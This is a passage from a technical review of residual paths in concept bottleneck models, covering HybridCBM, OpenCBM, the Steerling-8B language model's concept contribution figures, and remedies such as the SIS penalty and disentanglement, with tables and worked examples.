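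These learned vectors have the same form as the free vectors in Res-CBM. Liu and colleagues call them concepts because a language model translates them into text after training, but the translation has no effect on the predictions.

Liu and colleagues add losses to make the learned vectors describable, but these losses partly conflict, since one pushes the vectors away from the written concepts and another pulls the whole group towards them. When the only added loss was the one that ties each vector to a class, the vectors' average similarity to the class names was 72%. Adding the other losses reduced it to 40%. No part of the training measures what the written concepts miss, so a learned vector may supply missing information or may just put information they already contain into a more convenient form.

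Liu and colleagues tested different mixtures with the total number of vectors fixed. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 10 image datasets, on which a linear probe reached 87.1%. "Selected" means an algorithm chose the written concepts for relevance and variety.

| Vectors per class, written concepts | 0% learned | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, random | 81.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
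| 5, selected | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| 10, selected | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| 20, selected | 84.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.2 |

The biggest improvement came from the first learned vectors. Replacing one of the five concepts per class with a learned vector closed half of the gap to the probe when the concepts were random, and about a third when they were selected. Better written concepts therefore left less for the learned vectors to add, which agrees with the earlier comparisons of concept sets.

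Read from right to left, the table shows how much accuracy falls as written concepts replace learned vectors. With 10 vectors per class, replacing the first fifth lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, but replacing the last fifth lowered it by 1.2. A method that turns unnamed vectors into named concepts may therefore look successful until it replaces the last few vectors. In this test, though, the written concepts weren't chosen to replace particular vectors, and concepts chosen that way might lower accuracy less.

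Accuracy was highest with no written concepts. With at least 10 learned vectors per class, the model matched or slightly exceeded the linear probe. The written concepts are more useful when data is scarce. With one training image per class, the half-and-half model averaged 58.6% over 11 datasets, compared with 52.3% for the probe. With the full training sets, both reached 86.8%.

The criticism of Res-CBM's bank is reasonable in principle, but the published comparison gives it little support. HybridCBM only matched Res-CBM's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was half a point ahead on CIFAR-100. A limited bank should matter most for specialised subjects such as birds, and Shang and colleagues blamed it for their weak result there. But Liu and colleagues don't compare the two methods on CUB, the bird dataset.

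HybridCBM also has a vocabulary limit. Its translator was trained on about 1.7 million phrases from ConceptNet, image captions and a language model. A vector can move anywhere in the embedding space, but the translator can describe it only as well as this training allows. One description for baklava was "a food is arranged on a large platter", which fits many other dishes equally well. This limit affects the explanations produced after training, whereas the bank in Res-CBM restricts the vectors themselves during training.

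### A remainder created by the search

OpenCBM, the method in *Explain via Any Concept*, searches the remainder of a classifier's weights for missing words, but the paper gives no figures for the remainder after each word.

The search itself can leave a remainder, so such figures would measure more than missing concepts. It sets each word's weight, removes the word from the list and never adjusts the weight again. Suppose a class's weight vector is exactly t₁ + t₂, where the two word embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. The search then proceeds as follows.

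1. The squared length of the weight vector is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.
2. The best multiple of t₁ is 1.5. Subtracting it leaves −0.5t₁ + t₂, with a squared length of 0.75.
3. The best multiple of t₂ is now 0.75. Subtracting it leaves −0.5t₁ + 0.25t₂, with a squared length of 0.19.

About 6% of the original squared length remains, even though the two words can express the vector perfectly. The search would now look for other words to account for this remainder, although no more are needed. Refitting all the weights after each step would avoid the problem.

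The paper does include one example of how added concepts affect a single class. Accuracy on the yellow-breasted chat rose from 50% with three concepts from each of the 200 bird classes to 94.4% with five. Some of the new concepts, such as "medium-sized sparrow", came from other species, so a class can benefit from concepts that were not written for it.

The table lists what each method leaves unexplained when it finishes. These remainders are in different units, so we can't use them to tell which method found the most complete set of concepts.

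| Method | What a round adds | What counts as the residual | Stopping rule | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route, Interpret, Repeat | An expert with rules for more examples; no new concepts | A network for the examples that no expert covers | Coverage of 90%, or residual accuracy below 70% | 2–10% of test examples |
| CT-CBM | One concept from each group | A linear layer on the text embedding | Concepts alone reach 95% of the residual model's performance | No residual layer; accuracy from 6 points below to 1 point above the original BERT classifier |
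| HybridCBM | No rounds; all learned vectors train together | No separate residual; the learned vectors have a similar role | End of training | By default, half of the vectors are learned and have only generated descriptions |
| OpenCBM | The word closest to the remaining classifier weights | The part of the weights that the chosen words do not reproduce | Squared length below a threshold, or no candidates left | No published figures for each step |

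## How much of a language model's output still passes through the residual?

By its developer's measure, the language model Steerling-8B gets 12% to 16% of its output from the residual. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026. It has about eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. The other 84% to 88% comes from 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 concepts discovered during training, few of which have published names. Guide Labs reports one combined figure for both groups, but a small outside run suggests that the discovered concepts supply most of it.

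The classifiers in the earlier sections choose among at most a few hundred answers, but a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and its text can be about anything. Most earlier language models with concept layers were small or narrow. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for example, the one that Sun and colleagues published in 2025 used concepts that ChatGPT proposed for single tasks such as sorting news by topic. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest public language model with interpretability built into its design.

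### Three parts that always add up

At each position in a text, the network computes a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model scores every token y by the dot product h · W_y, where W_y is a vector it has learned for that token. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The supervised part k̂ is a weighted sum of the named concepts' vectors, and the discovered part û is a weighted sum of the discovered concepts' vectors. Two small networks read h and set the weights, which lie between 0 and 1. The residual ε is whatever is left, h − k̂ − û. The score of a token splits in the same way:

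score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The split is exact, so a user can compute how many points each concept added to each token's score. But ε is defined as whatever remains after subtracting k̂ and û from the hidden state, so the split is exact however good or bad the concepts are. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (5, 2). If k̂ is (1, 1) and û is (3, 0), then ε is (1, 1). If training had gone badly and k̂ were (2, −3), ε would be (0, 5). The sum is (5, 2) both times, so each token's score is the same in both cases, and random concepts would do as well as good ones while the residual is on.

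Ordinary benchmark scores don't test the concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% and 67.3% for two conventional models of similar size, LLaMA2 7B and OLMo 2 7B. These scores show that the network remained competent when trained with a concept layer, but not that it could do the same work through its concepts alone. Late in training, Guide Labs also limited each token to 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts to keep explanations short. With the residual on, this limit removes nothing from the output, because the residual, ε, carries whatever the excluded concepts had carried.

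Setting a concept's weight to zero changes the model's output only if the software keeps the residual ε at its old value. If the software recomputed ε after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change and the output would stay the same.

An earlier version of the design had no ε. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model in which only k̂ + û reaches the output. The paper uses "residual" for the part of the hidden state that the named concepts miss and the discovered ones have to learn. In that sense, Steerling-8B has two residuals, û and ε, and a discovered concept stops being part of the residual only when someone gives it an accurate name.

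### How training shrinks ε

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Its main training run minimises the prediction error plus three other losses, all with equal weight.

The concept loss ties the supervised concepts to their names. To get labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into a library of concepts called Atlas, and trained a classifier to label the whole training text in short chunks. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk. The loss therefore compares it with the predicted probability that the concept occurs at least once:

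1 − Π (1 − k_t)

where k_t is the concept's weight at token t and the product runs over the chunk. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 in a chunk of three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts:

L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

Here k̂* is the supervised part that the correct labels would produce, so the discovered concepts have to supply everything that the labelled concepts don't. If they did this perfectly, û would equal h − k̂*, and the residual would be ε = k̂* − k̂, which contains only the errors in the supervised predictions. This loss shrinks ε by moving its contents into û, but it doesn't name those contents.

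The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the supervised ones contain:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1))

Φ and Ψ hold the supervised and discovered parts for a batch of B tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the length of the hidden state. The loss is zero when no coordinate of one part is linearly correlated with any coordinate of the other, so it can be zero even if the two parts depend on each other nonlinearly.

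Guide Labs also applies dropout to the residual, as some image models do with their side paths. It randomly blanked out 10% of the residual in the main run and 30% in a shorter final run called mid-training. Taken literally, the published equations imply that the model can learn from prediction error to rely on its concepts only because of this dropout. When the residual is complete, changing a concept's weight does not change the output, so it cannot reduce the error.

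Steerling-8B has eight times as many named concepts as dimensions, but it still needs a residual because its concept weights are restricted. They lie between 0 and 1, training ties them to labels, and all but 32 of them are zero for any given token. A linear classifier with as many concepts would not need a residual, because it could give each concept any weight, positive or negative.

### The developer's figures

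*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls its main measure "concept contribution" and defines it as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

averaged over predictions on text that the model did not train on. Early in the main run, the value was 62%. It reached 85.1% by the end of the run and 87.6% after mid-training, which puts the residual's share at 38%, 14.9% and 12.4%. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, gives a figure of over 84%.

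None of these figures separates supervised from discovered concepts. The formula computes a term for each before adding them, so reporting both would have required no extra computation.

The formula can also overstate the concepts' share, because it takes the absolute values of the supervised and discovered terms before adding them. Suppose the supervised concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The formula gives a concept contribution of 9/10, or 90%, but the concepts together supply only 1 point of the final 2, the same as the residual. Training could plausibly produce such cancellation, because a label covers a whole chunk. At a token in the chunk that is unrelated to the labelled concept, the reconstruction loss pushes the discovered part to subtract that concept's vector.

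The residual's share fell by more than half during training, even though the set of named concepts did not change. Some of this fall happened while the two groups of concepts were becoming harder to tell apart. The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the main run, then rose sharply while the concept contribution was still climbing. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavy masking of the training text and the gradual replacement of correct concept labels with the model's own predictions.

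Mid-training lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, helped by a second term that keeps ε independent of the supervised concepts. Mid-training also changed the text, the masking, the dropout rate and the number of active concepts, so the small rise in concept contribution can't be attributed to any one change. The August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds a round of training on instructions. Concept contribution rose again, but so did the overlap between supervised and discovered concepts, and Guide Labs isn't sure why.

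The most relevant result in the release post comes from removing the residual, ε, so that the output depends only on the concepts, k̂ + û. Guide Labs compared benchmark scores with and without ε and found "only a small effect" on several tasks. This is better evidence than any share of the score, because removing ε actually restricts the model. However, many standard benchmark tasks only require a model to rank a few given answers. Removing ε might harm free text more, since one bad token can spoil everything after it.

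The test also leaves all 101,196 discovered concepts in place. Measuring how well the model performs with only the named concepts would require removing û as well. Neither the release post nor the four interpretability metrics in the June report include that experiment, but outsiders could run it because the weights are public.

*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) is the only one of these sources that reports separate shares for supervised and discovered concepts. Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Supervised concepts accounted for 7% to 18% at each token, and discovered concepts for most of the rest. The post doesn't define what these percentages measure, and one short sentence is a very small sample.

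If those percentages describe how the concept module's 84% divides, the named concepts supply roughly 6% to 15% of the output, the discovered concepts 69% to 78%, and the residual, ε, the remaining 16%. This estimate is rough, but even if it were wrong by a wide margin, the named concepts would still supply less than half of the output.

### More computing power, the same concepts

Guide Labs trained many smaller models to see how the concept contribution changes with scale. Some were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and others were conventional models that predict the next token. Their training used between about 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The researchers then fitted the curve

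share(C) = e − A · C^(−β)

where C is the number of operations and e is the share that the curve approaches as C grows without limit.

The concept contribution rose with computing power in both kinds of model. Among the diffusion models, it rose by an average of about seven percentage points for every tenfold increase. The curve predicted 91.9% for Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but the measured value was 87.6%. Guide Labs counts this as a close prediction because the error is less than five percentage points. The error is larger relative to the residual, ε, which supplies 12.4% of the total, about 50% more than the 8.1% the curve predicted.

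The curve also provides little evidence about where the rise ends. It explains only about half of the variation among the small diffusion models. Its best estimate of e is 100%, but the 90% interval runs from 85.6% to 100%. Steerling-8B's value is already inside that interval, so the data are compatible with the residual either disappearing at a very large scale or having almost stopped shrinking.

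All these models used the same library of named concepts. A larger model may recognise those concepts better, or its discovered concepts may account for more of the hidden state. A combined figure doesn't separate these two effects.

### Three experiments on the design

Before the main run, Guide Labs tested its design choices on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. Three of these experiments are directly relevant to the residual.

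| Change | Concept contribution | Language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Five discovered concepts for each named one, instead of three | No measurable difference | No improvement |
| A free vector for each discovered concept, instead of a compressed form | About 90% instead of 80% | No measurable difference |
| No residual during training | 100% by construction | Clearly worse |

In the first experiment, adding tens of thousands of discovered concepts did not reduce the residual's share. Guide Labs concluded that more of them were not useful to the model, but the way their vectors are compressed suggests another explanation. To save memory, the model builds all the discovered vectors from the same 256 directions, so any weighted sum of them stays in the space those directions span, however many concepts there are. Going from three to five discovered concepts per named concept therefore added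 more ways to combine the same directions, but no new directions for representing what was missing.

The second experiment supports this reading. The residual's share was about 10% when each discovered concept had its own free vector and about 20% when the vectors were compressed. Guide Labs accepted the larger residual because free vectors would have taken about 414 million parameters in Steerling-8B, compared with 27 million in compressed form. Some of what the residual carries is therefore there because the vectors were compressed to save memory, and it can't be used to identify concepts the library lacks.

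The third experiment trained a model without the residual, ε, from the start. Its prediction error stayed higher than that of the model with a residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so its advantage over chance was only about half as large. Guide Labs decided to keep the residual.

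That result is hard to reconcile with two others from the same company. Ismail and colleagues found that models with the December design, which also had no ε, had almost the same accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, as models without a concept module. Removing ε from the finished Steerling-8B also reportedly did little harm.

The compressed vectors may explain part of the first conflict. The December post describes a separate learned vector for each discovered concept, whereas the model in the third experiment had to fit everything unnamed into 256 directions. A free-vector model trained without a residual would have shown how much of the damage came from the compression. As for the second conflict, training a model without a residual differs from removing the residual afterwards. A network trained with a complete hidden state can first become good at predicting text, then learn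 to rely on its concepts because of dropout. Without a residual, it has to learn through concept weights that are unreliable at first.

### Names for the discovered concepts

Guide Labs has not said how many of the 101,196 discovered concepts have names. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) mentions "thousands of novel concepts" and presents a sample of 50. The discovered concepts it describes include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written out as words, typing errors and broken Unicode characters.

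To name a discovered vector U_j, the researchers compute U_j · W_y for every token y and label the concept if the tokens with the highest values share a recognisable theme. This shows which tokens an active concept promotes, but not what activates it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favourite" might respond to British authors, to British topics or only to earlier British spellings in the same text.

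Guide Labs checked the quality of the discovered concepts by comparing them with the supervised ones. A coherence score calculated from the model's own vectors was mostly 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for supervised ones. A language model, given each concept's top tokens and label, also rated how crisp the concept was. Both groups mostly scored 7 or 8 out of 10. But the same tokens had suggested the label, so a high rating means that the label summarises them well. It doesn't establish that the concept has the same meaning in actual texts.

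The names of the supervised concepts have been checked more thoroughly, including by people. Guide Labs took 100 concepts from the library and listed the words that occur unusually often in passages with each label. Nine annotators who saw only these words found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their sources. The library's own names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

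This study is good evidence that most names in the library fit the labelled text. It doesn't test Steerling-8B's vectors, which could drift away from those names during training. To check the vectors, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The rating depends heavily on the training method. In a small-scale test, a model that gradually stopped receiving correct concept labels during training scored only about 2.6, while one that kept receiving them half the time scored about 3.7. The two models performed equally well on language tasks, so language performance didn't show that the first model's names had stopped fitting.

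### Changing the output through the concepts

Guide Labs calls intervening on a language model's concepts "steering". Its usual method adds a concept's vector to the hidden state in the later layers, before the split into three parts. This is a weak test of the concept layer because the parts always sum to h, so the added vector can reach the output through û or ε even if the concept's own weight does not change.

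Something like this seems to have happened after the main training run. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own weight did not rise, however much of the vector was added. Guide Labs then included steering exercises in mid-training, which rewarded the model for activating the right concept and for producing words typical of it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the target concept's average presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and average text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

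Morishige changed the concept weights directly, which is closer to an intervention in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The prompt was a question about what matters most when renting an apartment. Without steering, the model wrote about location and nearby schools. With the weight for relations between tenants and landlords set to 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At 3 or above, the output degenerated into repeated tokens. The example shows that a named concept can influence the output, although a weight of 2 is twice the highest value the model can produce on its own.

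A larger outside test found no effect specific to the named concepts. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) asked Steerling-8B to identify urgent medical cases among 400 short patient descriptions. Without steering, it flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. They then changed the weights of 20 named concepts associated with each type of danger in 132 dangerous cases, of which the model had missed 85 and caught 47. Their best setting corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the correct answers. Suppressing 20 random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference between the two interventions was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

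Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept weights were below 0.01 and concluded that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's internal representation. But the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is 27 concepts, close to the 32 that Guide Labs allows for each token. The design is supposed to produce weights near zero for nearly all concepts, and a few active concepts can still have a large effect.

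Suppressing random concepts should have changed very little, because nearly all of them must have had weights close to zero already. Yet the model's answer changed in 55 of the 132 cases. If the model had answered every case again at random, flagging 36% of them as before, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 correct answers, which is close to the observed 26 and 29. Basu and colleagues specify deterministic text generation for two of the other three methods they tested, but not for this one, so much of the apparent effect of steering may be chance variation between answers.

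## Why do models keep using a residual they do not need?

Nobody knows how much of its residual Steerling-8B needs, because nobody has a set of concepts that is sufficient for writing text. Adding two digits is a simpler case, because a model with a concept for each digit can compute the sum without a residual. Debot and Marra trained several models on this task and found that the ones trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on their residuals.

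Models likely keep using the residual because training for accuracy does not reward them for using concepts instead of the residual. The residual also often contains copies of the concepts, and a simple predictor may need the residual to combine them.

### Five models and two tasks

In the digit task, MNIST-Addition, each input is a pair of images of handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits shown. The answer is their sum, from 0 to 18. The other task uses CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as "blond hair". Debot and Marra used "male", "young" and "attractive" as the answers and the remaining attributes as concepts. These concepts don't fully determine the answers, so a residual can supply some of the missing information.

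The five models differ in what they can compute from the concepts once the residual is off.

| Model | Residual | Predictor | Rules it can compute with the residual off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | An embedding | Neural network | Any |
| Concept Embedding Model | Two embeddings per concept | Neural network | Any |
| Linear Residual Model | An embedding | Linear layer | Linear only |
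| Deep Concept Reasoner | A logical rule written for each input | Applies the rule | Linear only |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice among learned rules | Applies the chosen rule | Whatever its learned rules can express together |

All five models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, and errors in the final answer don't affect how they learn to recognise concepts. Both choices limit leakage, so extra information has to go through the residual.

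Debot and Marra trained each model with and without a penalty on residual use. With the penalty, the model makes two predictions for each training example. One uses the residual, and the other replaces it with a learned vector that is the same for every input. Training then maximises

log-probability of the correct answer + α · log-probability of the correct concepts − β · distance between the two predictions

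If the probability of "young" is 90% with the residual and 60% without it, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.3β. The model can lower the penalty by predicting better from its concepts or by giving up some of what the residual adds. Debot and Marra tried 12 values of β from 0.0001 to 5.

They measured dependence with SIS, the share of labels that stay the same when the residual is off. For the digit task, they counted a label as unchanged only if all 19 yes-or-no outputs agreed. Otherwise, an answer that changed from 8 to 9 would count as 89% agreement, because only two outputs would differ.

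The paper plots the scores instead of listing them, but the pattern is clear. Without the penalty, the most accurate models had a low SIS, even on the digit task with a neural predictor, where the residual was unnecessary. With the penalty, models with neural predictors reached high accuracy on the digits while hardly using the residual. Training without the penalty had therefore failed to find a solution available from the concepts alone.

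On CelebA, a stronger penalty generally reduced accuracy, but models could rely less on the residual with very little loss of accuracy. The most accurate linear model reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" were on unnamed residual features without the penalty and on concepts such as "gray hair" with it. Much of the total weight also moved from the residual to the concepts. Choosing the most accurate model favours weak penalties, so the 0.19-point difference does not show how much accuracy would be lost by switching the residual off completely.

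A penalty on the difference between two predictions should raise a score that measures their agreement, so interventions provide more independent evidence. When Debot and Marra corrected more and more concepts in random order, the corrections improved accuracy more in models trained with the penalty.

### Training has no reason to prefer the concepts

Moving weight from the concepts to the residual can leave every prediction unchanged, so training for accuracy doesn't favour either one. This explains why some dependence on the residual can remain, but not why that dependence is so high.

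Models may keep using the residual partly because it has many features. Suppose nine of them are exact copies of the concept "gray hair". The weights on the concept and its copies then receive the same gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. If all ten weights start at zero, they stay equal, and nine tenths of the concept's effect passes through the residual. Debot and Marra tried embedding sizes of 64, 128 and 256, which are large enough to hold many copies. The same effect may help explain why the models of Marcou and colleagues responded to corrections when they had 20 residual variables but barely responded when they had 500.

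The residual is also more adaptable than the concepts. During training, errors in the final answer can reshape the residual into whatever predicts that answer best, but they can't change the meaning of a concept such as "the first digit is 3".

Mistakes in concept recognition do not seem to fully explain the dependence. If a model sometimes reads a 3 as an 8, a residual with access to the image can correct the sum. But in 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues gave their predictor the true concept values during training, and their plain residual model for CUB still relied almost entirely on its residual, although the concepts were enough on their own.

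Using the residual as well as the concepts can reduce the training loss even after every answer is correct. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the concepts alone give a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.051. A residual that raises the probability to 99% lowers the loss to 0.010, although the predicted label stays the same.

### The residual copies the concepts

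The plain residual model that Zabounidis and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in 2023 is a clear example of copying. Its concepts were the dataset's 20 groups of classes, and it was 60% accurate. Replacing each image's group with another image's should have made nearly all of its answers wrong, but accuracy fell only to 59%. The residual must have contained the group as well as the class within it.

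In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis and colleagues call this duplication concept-residual overlap. They found it in standard models trained on CelebA, CIFAR-100, AwA2, CUB and OAI, a set of knee X-rays for grading arthritis.

A wider residual can make the problem worse. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of plain residual models with correct concepts peaked at about two residual features and then declined. With a penalty on shared information, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added features.

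### A linear predictor needs help to combine concepts

Take two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, each present half the time. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present, a rule known as XOR. A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "yes" if the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would have to satisfy these conditions:

- Neither concept present: b < 0
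- Only c₁ present: w₁ + b > 0
- Only c₂ present: w₂ + b > 0
- Both present: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two conditions for a single concept gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so a linear predictor gets at most three of the four cases right, which is 75% accuracy.

Debot and Marra solve the task with two residual features: z₁ is 1 when only c₁ is present, and z₂ is 1 when only c₂ is present. The output z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 is then always correct, although the concepts have no weight. With the residual fixed, every input gets the same label, so SIS is 50%.

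A model can make the same predictions while depending less on the residual. Let a single residual feature z be 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, and let the output be c₁ + c₂ − 2z − 0.4. The average of z is 0.25.

| Concepts present | Correct answer | Output | Output with z fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | −0.4 (no) | −0.9 (no) |
| Only c₁ | yes | 0.6 (yes) | 0.1 (yes) |
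| Only c₂ | yes | 0.6 (yes) | 0.1 (yes) |
| Both | no | −0.4 (no) | 1.1 (**yes**) |

SIS is now 75%, the highest possible for a linear predictor that answers every case correctly. Both models have the same concepts and accuracy, so the two-feature version's extra dependence on the residual is unnecessary. The remaining 25% comes from the limits of the linear layer.

Linear models had the same difficulty on the digit task. They were either accurate and fully dependent on the residual, or independent of it and very inaccurate. For example, the output for the sum 9 should be "yes" for 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 but "no" for 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. A linear model of the digits can't get all four cases right, for the same reason it can't compute XOR.

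The contradiction arises because the models decide separately whether each sum is correct. A linear layer that picks the sum with the highest score can add two digits without error. It can give each sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the digits. For 3 and 5, the scores of 7, 8 and 9 are 63, 64 and 63, so the layer picks 8. This score is linear in the concepts, since "the first digit is 3" contributes 6s. Whether a model needs its residual can therefore depend on the form of its output as well as on its concepts.

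The Concept Memory Reasoner should have been able to avoid the problem. With its residual off, it applies all its learned rules and answers "yes" if any of them holds, so two rules are enough for XOR: "c₁ without c₂" and "c₂ without c₁". However, training didn't find suitable rules for the digit task. Debot and Marra then gave the model rules from decision trees trained on the true concepts and answers, and let it learn three more. With the same concepts as before, it became almost perfectly accurate and hardly used its residual.

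### Penalising shared information

Zabounidis and colleagues train what they call disentangled models to keep concept information out of the residual. Their 2023 paper compares linear and nonlinear ways to do this.

One linear method penalises the squared covariances between concepts and residual features, but this can miss much of the overlap between them. A residual feature that encodes the XOR of c₁ and c₂ has zero covariance with each, because knowing either concept alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. The published formula also omits pairs with the same index, so the first residual feature could copy the first concept without a penalty.

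Mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships. To estimate it, a second network q learns to guess the residual r from the concepts c. The estimate is

average of log q(r | c) for matching pairs − average of log q(r | c) for mismatched pairs

A matching pair comes from one image, and a mismatched pair combines the concepts of one image with the residual of another. The estimate is the average for matching pairs minus the average for mismatched pairs, so averages of −1 and −3 give an estimate of 2. If the residual is unrelated to the concepts, the averages are equal and the estimate is zero. The main model is penalised for a high estimate while it learns to predict the answer, and q keeps learning alongside it.

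The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the 2023 tests. The CUB version uses each photograph's original attribute labels, which are noisy.

| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
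| Knee X-rays | No residual | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| Knee X-rays | Plain residual | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| Knee X-rays | Mutual-information penalty | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
| CUB, noisy labels | No residual | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| CUB, noisy labels | Plain residual | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| CUB, noisy labels | Mutual-information penalty | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |

On CIFAR-100, the penalty made the model use its concepts without lowering its accuracy. Correct groups raised accuracy to 83%, and wrong groups reduced it to 8%. On the X-rays, a random residual lowered the penalised model's accuracy by only one point, but the model with no residual was simpler and two points more accurate. The penalty has a different drawback on CUB, where the labels are noisy, because it makes the model depend more on unreliable concepts.

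In the 2026 paper, Zabounidis and colleagues report that the penalty makes the model rely on the concepts again and makes interventions robust, without lowering accuracy. In the 2023 tests, including the standard version of CUB, the penalty lowered accuracy by zero to five points compared with a plain residual.

A low overlap estimate does not guarantee that corrections will work. On CIFAR-100, with 8 to 32 residual features, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, while linear correlation explained at most 13%. On CUB, with the same numbers of residual features, neither measure was consistently better, and neither explained more than 57% of the variation.

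### Does removing the overlap remove the dependence?

Debot and Marra argue that removing overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to rely on its concepts alone. It isn't necessary because a predictor can ignore the residual, whatever it contains. Their penalised neural models on the digit task hardly used the residual, although training did not penalise overlap.

Removing the overlap between the residual and the concepts isn't enough to stop a model from relying on the residual, because the residual can also contain useful information unrelated to the concepts. On CIFAR-100, where the concepts are 20 groups of five classes, an ideal residual would distinguish the classes within a group and reveal nothing about the group itself. The groups alone allow at most 20% accuracy, so a model that is 60% accurate must change at least 40% of its predicted labels when the residual is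 turned off.

This part of the objection is weaker when the concepts are sufficient. If the concepts determine the answer and the residual is independent of them, the residual is also independent of the answer. It is then just noise, and training for accuracy gives the model a reason to ignore it. The X-ray result comes close to this case. On the standard version of CUB, however, a random residual lowered the penalised model's accuracy from 76% to 44%, even though the model without a residual reached 75%. Including the residual improved accuracy by one point, but randomising it changed at least 32% of the model's predictions, probably because the penalty had removed only part of the overlap between the residual and the concepts.

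Removing overlap can also reduce accuracy. In the Concept Memory Reasoner, the residual selects which rule to apply. If the concepts contain all the relevant information, a residual independent of them can only select a rule at random. The XOR model has the same problem, because the residual features it needs are combinations of the concepts. A perfect mutual-information penalty would rule out those features and bring a linear predictor's accuracy back to 75%. Debot and Marra support this point with examples rather than an experiment on disentangled models.

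### Comparing the remedies

The remedies all change how a model trains, but they penalise different things.

| Remedy | What training penalises | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIS penalty | Differences between predictions with and without the residual | Lower accuracy if the concepts or the predictor are inadequate |
| Residual dropout | Wrong answers while the residual is off | The residual can still change answers when it is on |
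| Training the concept part first | Wrong answers from the concept part alone | The residual can still outvote the concepts |
| Disentanglement | Information shared by concepts and residual | Up to five points of accuracy in the 2023 tests, and an additional network to train |

CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses residual dropout. Debot and Marra added this dropout to their Concept Residual Model. On CelebA, it raised SIS only as far as possible without reducing accuracy.

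This is expected, because dropout rewards the model for answering correctly without the residual, while the SIS penalty rewards it for giving the same answer with and without the residual. If the concepts lead to the wrong answer for a face and the residual corrects it, the SIS penalty discourages the correction but dropout does not.

The difference matters less when the concepts suffice. Let a be a model's accuracy with its residual and b its accuracy with the residual off. Both predictions are correct, and therefore equal, for at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, so

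SIS ≥ a + b − 1

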